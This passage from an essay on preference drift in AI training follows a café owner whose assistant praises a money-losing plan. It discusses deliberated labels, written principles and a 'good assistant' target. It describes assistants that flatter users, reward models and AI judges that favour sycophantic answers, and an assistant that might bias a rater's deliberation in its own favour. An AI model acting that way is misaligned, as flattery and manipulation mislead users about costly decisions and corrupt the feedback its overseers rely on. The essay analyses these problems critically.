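A rater can also take time to think before rating. The café owner could read the accounts with the wages included, see the best case for each answer, wait a day and then choose. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines changes in people's moral preferences over time, suggests that developers should ideally learn from some changes and ignore others. Later choices should count if they reflect better-formed views, but earlier choices may be the better guide if people have since stopped considering all the information. The right correction depends on what caused the change, and developers can't tell that from the choices alone.

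Deliberated labels are expensive to collect, so most labels would still be quick ones, and pooling the two kinds loses much of the benefit of deliberation. Suppose 60% of raters prefer praise at first but only 35% do after deliberating. If a tenth of the labels come from deliberation, raters prefer praise in 57.5% of all comparisons, and the reward model still scores it 0.30 higher than correction. With λ = 0.1, an assistant that initially praises and corrects equally often will praise the plan about 95% of the time after training. Training on the deliberated labels alone would make praise rare. A developer would do better to use the deliberated labels to correct the quick ones, or as a test that a new assistant must pass before release.

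Whoever runs the deliberation can influence its outcome. If the assistant selects the facts, summarises the arguments or comforts the owner as she reads, it may bias her considered judgment in its own favour. Having independent experts prepare the material in advance, without knowing which assistant gave which answer, reduces that risk. It does not remove the influence of the previous six months, because someone who has learned to distrust critics may spend the day thinking of reasons to dismiss them.

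Developers can ask people what a good answer should respect, instead of asking them to choose between answers. In moral graph elicitation, one of the methods that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, people describe the values that should guide an answer in a particular situation and judge which values are wiser there. The café owner might click on the praise but say she wants advice that protects her savings, which would give the developer a reason to discount her click.

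The assistant may influence her stated values as much as it influences her clicks. After six months of praise, she may sincerely say that she most values an adviser who believes in her. Broad values are also open to interpretation. "Support" could mean helping her avoid a loss or cheering her on, and the Meta team's rubric for supportiveness penalised answers that challenged the user. An AI interviewer might suggest the flattering meaning without anyone noticing. Developers could reduce both problems by asking about specific trade-offs, such as whether she would want to hear about an error that would cost her a year's savings even if she had asked for encouragement.

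Written principles make the decision depend less on individual raters. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats reliance on the assistant as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming can reasonably rely on the assistant to write it. The café owner would be less likely to endorse relying on it for confidence in plans she never checks. Because a written principle does not change each time users press thumbs up, it could interrupt the loop even if their preferences have shifted.

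But the people who write the principle then decide what counts as reflection and what a reflective person would endorse, and they work for a company that benefits when people use its product. They also use assistants, and if years of agreeable AI changed their idea of good advice, they could write that change into the next version of the principles. An AI judge also has to interpret the text, and one that favours sycophantic answers, as the commercial models did in the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, might conclude that the owner would endorse almost anything she enjoys. Publishing the principles at least lets outsiders object to them, which they can't do with the weights of a reward model.

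### Good assistance as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, often on the spot, and those preferences vary with context and with other people's views. An assistant that maximises preferences treats them as fundamental, although they derive from values and reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead train a general-purpose assistant towards the ideal of a good assistant, by standards that the people affected negotiate and agree on.

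In their sketch, such an assistant would stay uncertain about what someone values, leave hard choices to her while helping her make them well, and put her values ahead of her immediate requests when the two conflict. It would also let those values grow without manipulating them, and respect other people's interests. For the café owner, that probably means mentioning the wages, explaining why they matter and leaving the decision to her.

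According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, annotators in much of RLHF already report how well an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful and truthful, and not what they want for themselves. On this view, an annotator whose growing taste for praise affects her labels has become a less accurate judge of the same standard, much like a teacher who starts giving higher marks for flattery. The developer has no obligation to train towards her new taste. This is harder to argue for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users, since nobody gave them a standard to apply.

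Even with a different target, assistants still have to learn the standard from somebody's labels, so a drift that the judges share would still distort training. The ideal also leaves open which of the café owner's values a good assistant should respect, since she valued candour in January but values encouragement in June. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot give a definitive list of standards, and expect society to work them out. Their proposal does add a reason to respect either wish, based on what a decent adviser owes a client rather than on adding up scores.

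### Respecting a present wish for support

A decent adviser might sometimes give her the encouragement she asks for. She is an adult spending her own money, and the assistant knows only what she has typed. She may have heard the objections from her accountant, bank and sister, and want help with her nerves before signing the lease. A developer who dismisses her June preference as the product of flattery could be wrong about its cause, and could dismiss any inconvenient preference the same way. Carroll and colleagues similarly worry that nudging Diana for the sake of her better self might simply be paternalistic, meaning that it overrides her wishes for her own good.

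Harsanyi offers a way to weigh this. He argues that people place value on choosing freely, apart from the value of what they choose. He was writing about how strictly morality should regulate people's lives, but the idea carries over. If *W*₁ is the value of the best outcome, *W*₂ the value of the outcome she would choose and *V* the value of choosing for herself, her choice is acceptable when

$$W_2 + V \geq W_1$$

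A harmless request for kind words about a hobby easily passes this test, but a plan that would cost her the savings she lives on may not. Other people's losses, such as those of unpaid staff, also count. The test gives little support for withholding the facts, because choosing a plan without knowing that it loses money is not much of a free choice.

In most cases, the assistant can support her without endorsing the error. It can acknowledge how much work she has put in, mention the wages once, offer to look for a cheaper site, and drop the subject if she says she has already considered it. The experiments on political arguments, which separated validation from one-sided facts, suggest that this approach is practical. Some requests rule out this compromise, such as when she says in advance that she wants to hear nothing negative. People who are grieving or exhausted may have good reason to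 ask for that, at least for an evening.

An earlier instruction can conflict with a later one. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. If the café owner said in January, "Always tell me when my numbers are wrong", she was deliberately binding her later self, which is different from having an old preference that nobody asked her about. In June the assistant could remind her of the instruction and ask whether she still wants it. That leaves the decision to her and lets her notice and think about the change in her preferences.

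She also has authority only over her own conversations, not other people's. The assistant can encourage her in June if she asks it to, and the developer can still leave her thumbs up for that encouragement out of the labels that train the next shared model. This would protect other users from a preference that the assistant may have induced in her. It would not protect her if the developer used the same ratings to personalise her own assistant, because each update would then respond to a preference that the previous update might have strengthened.
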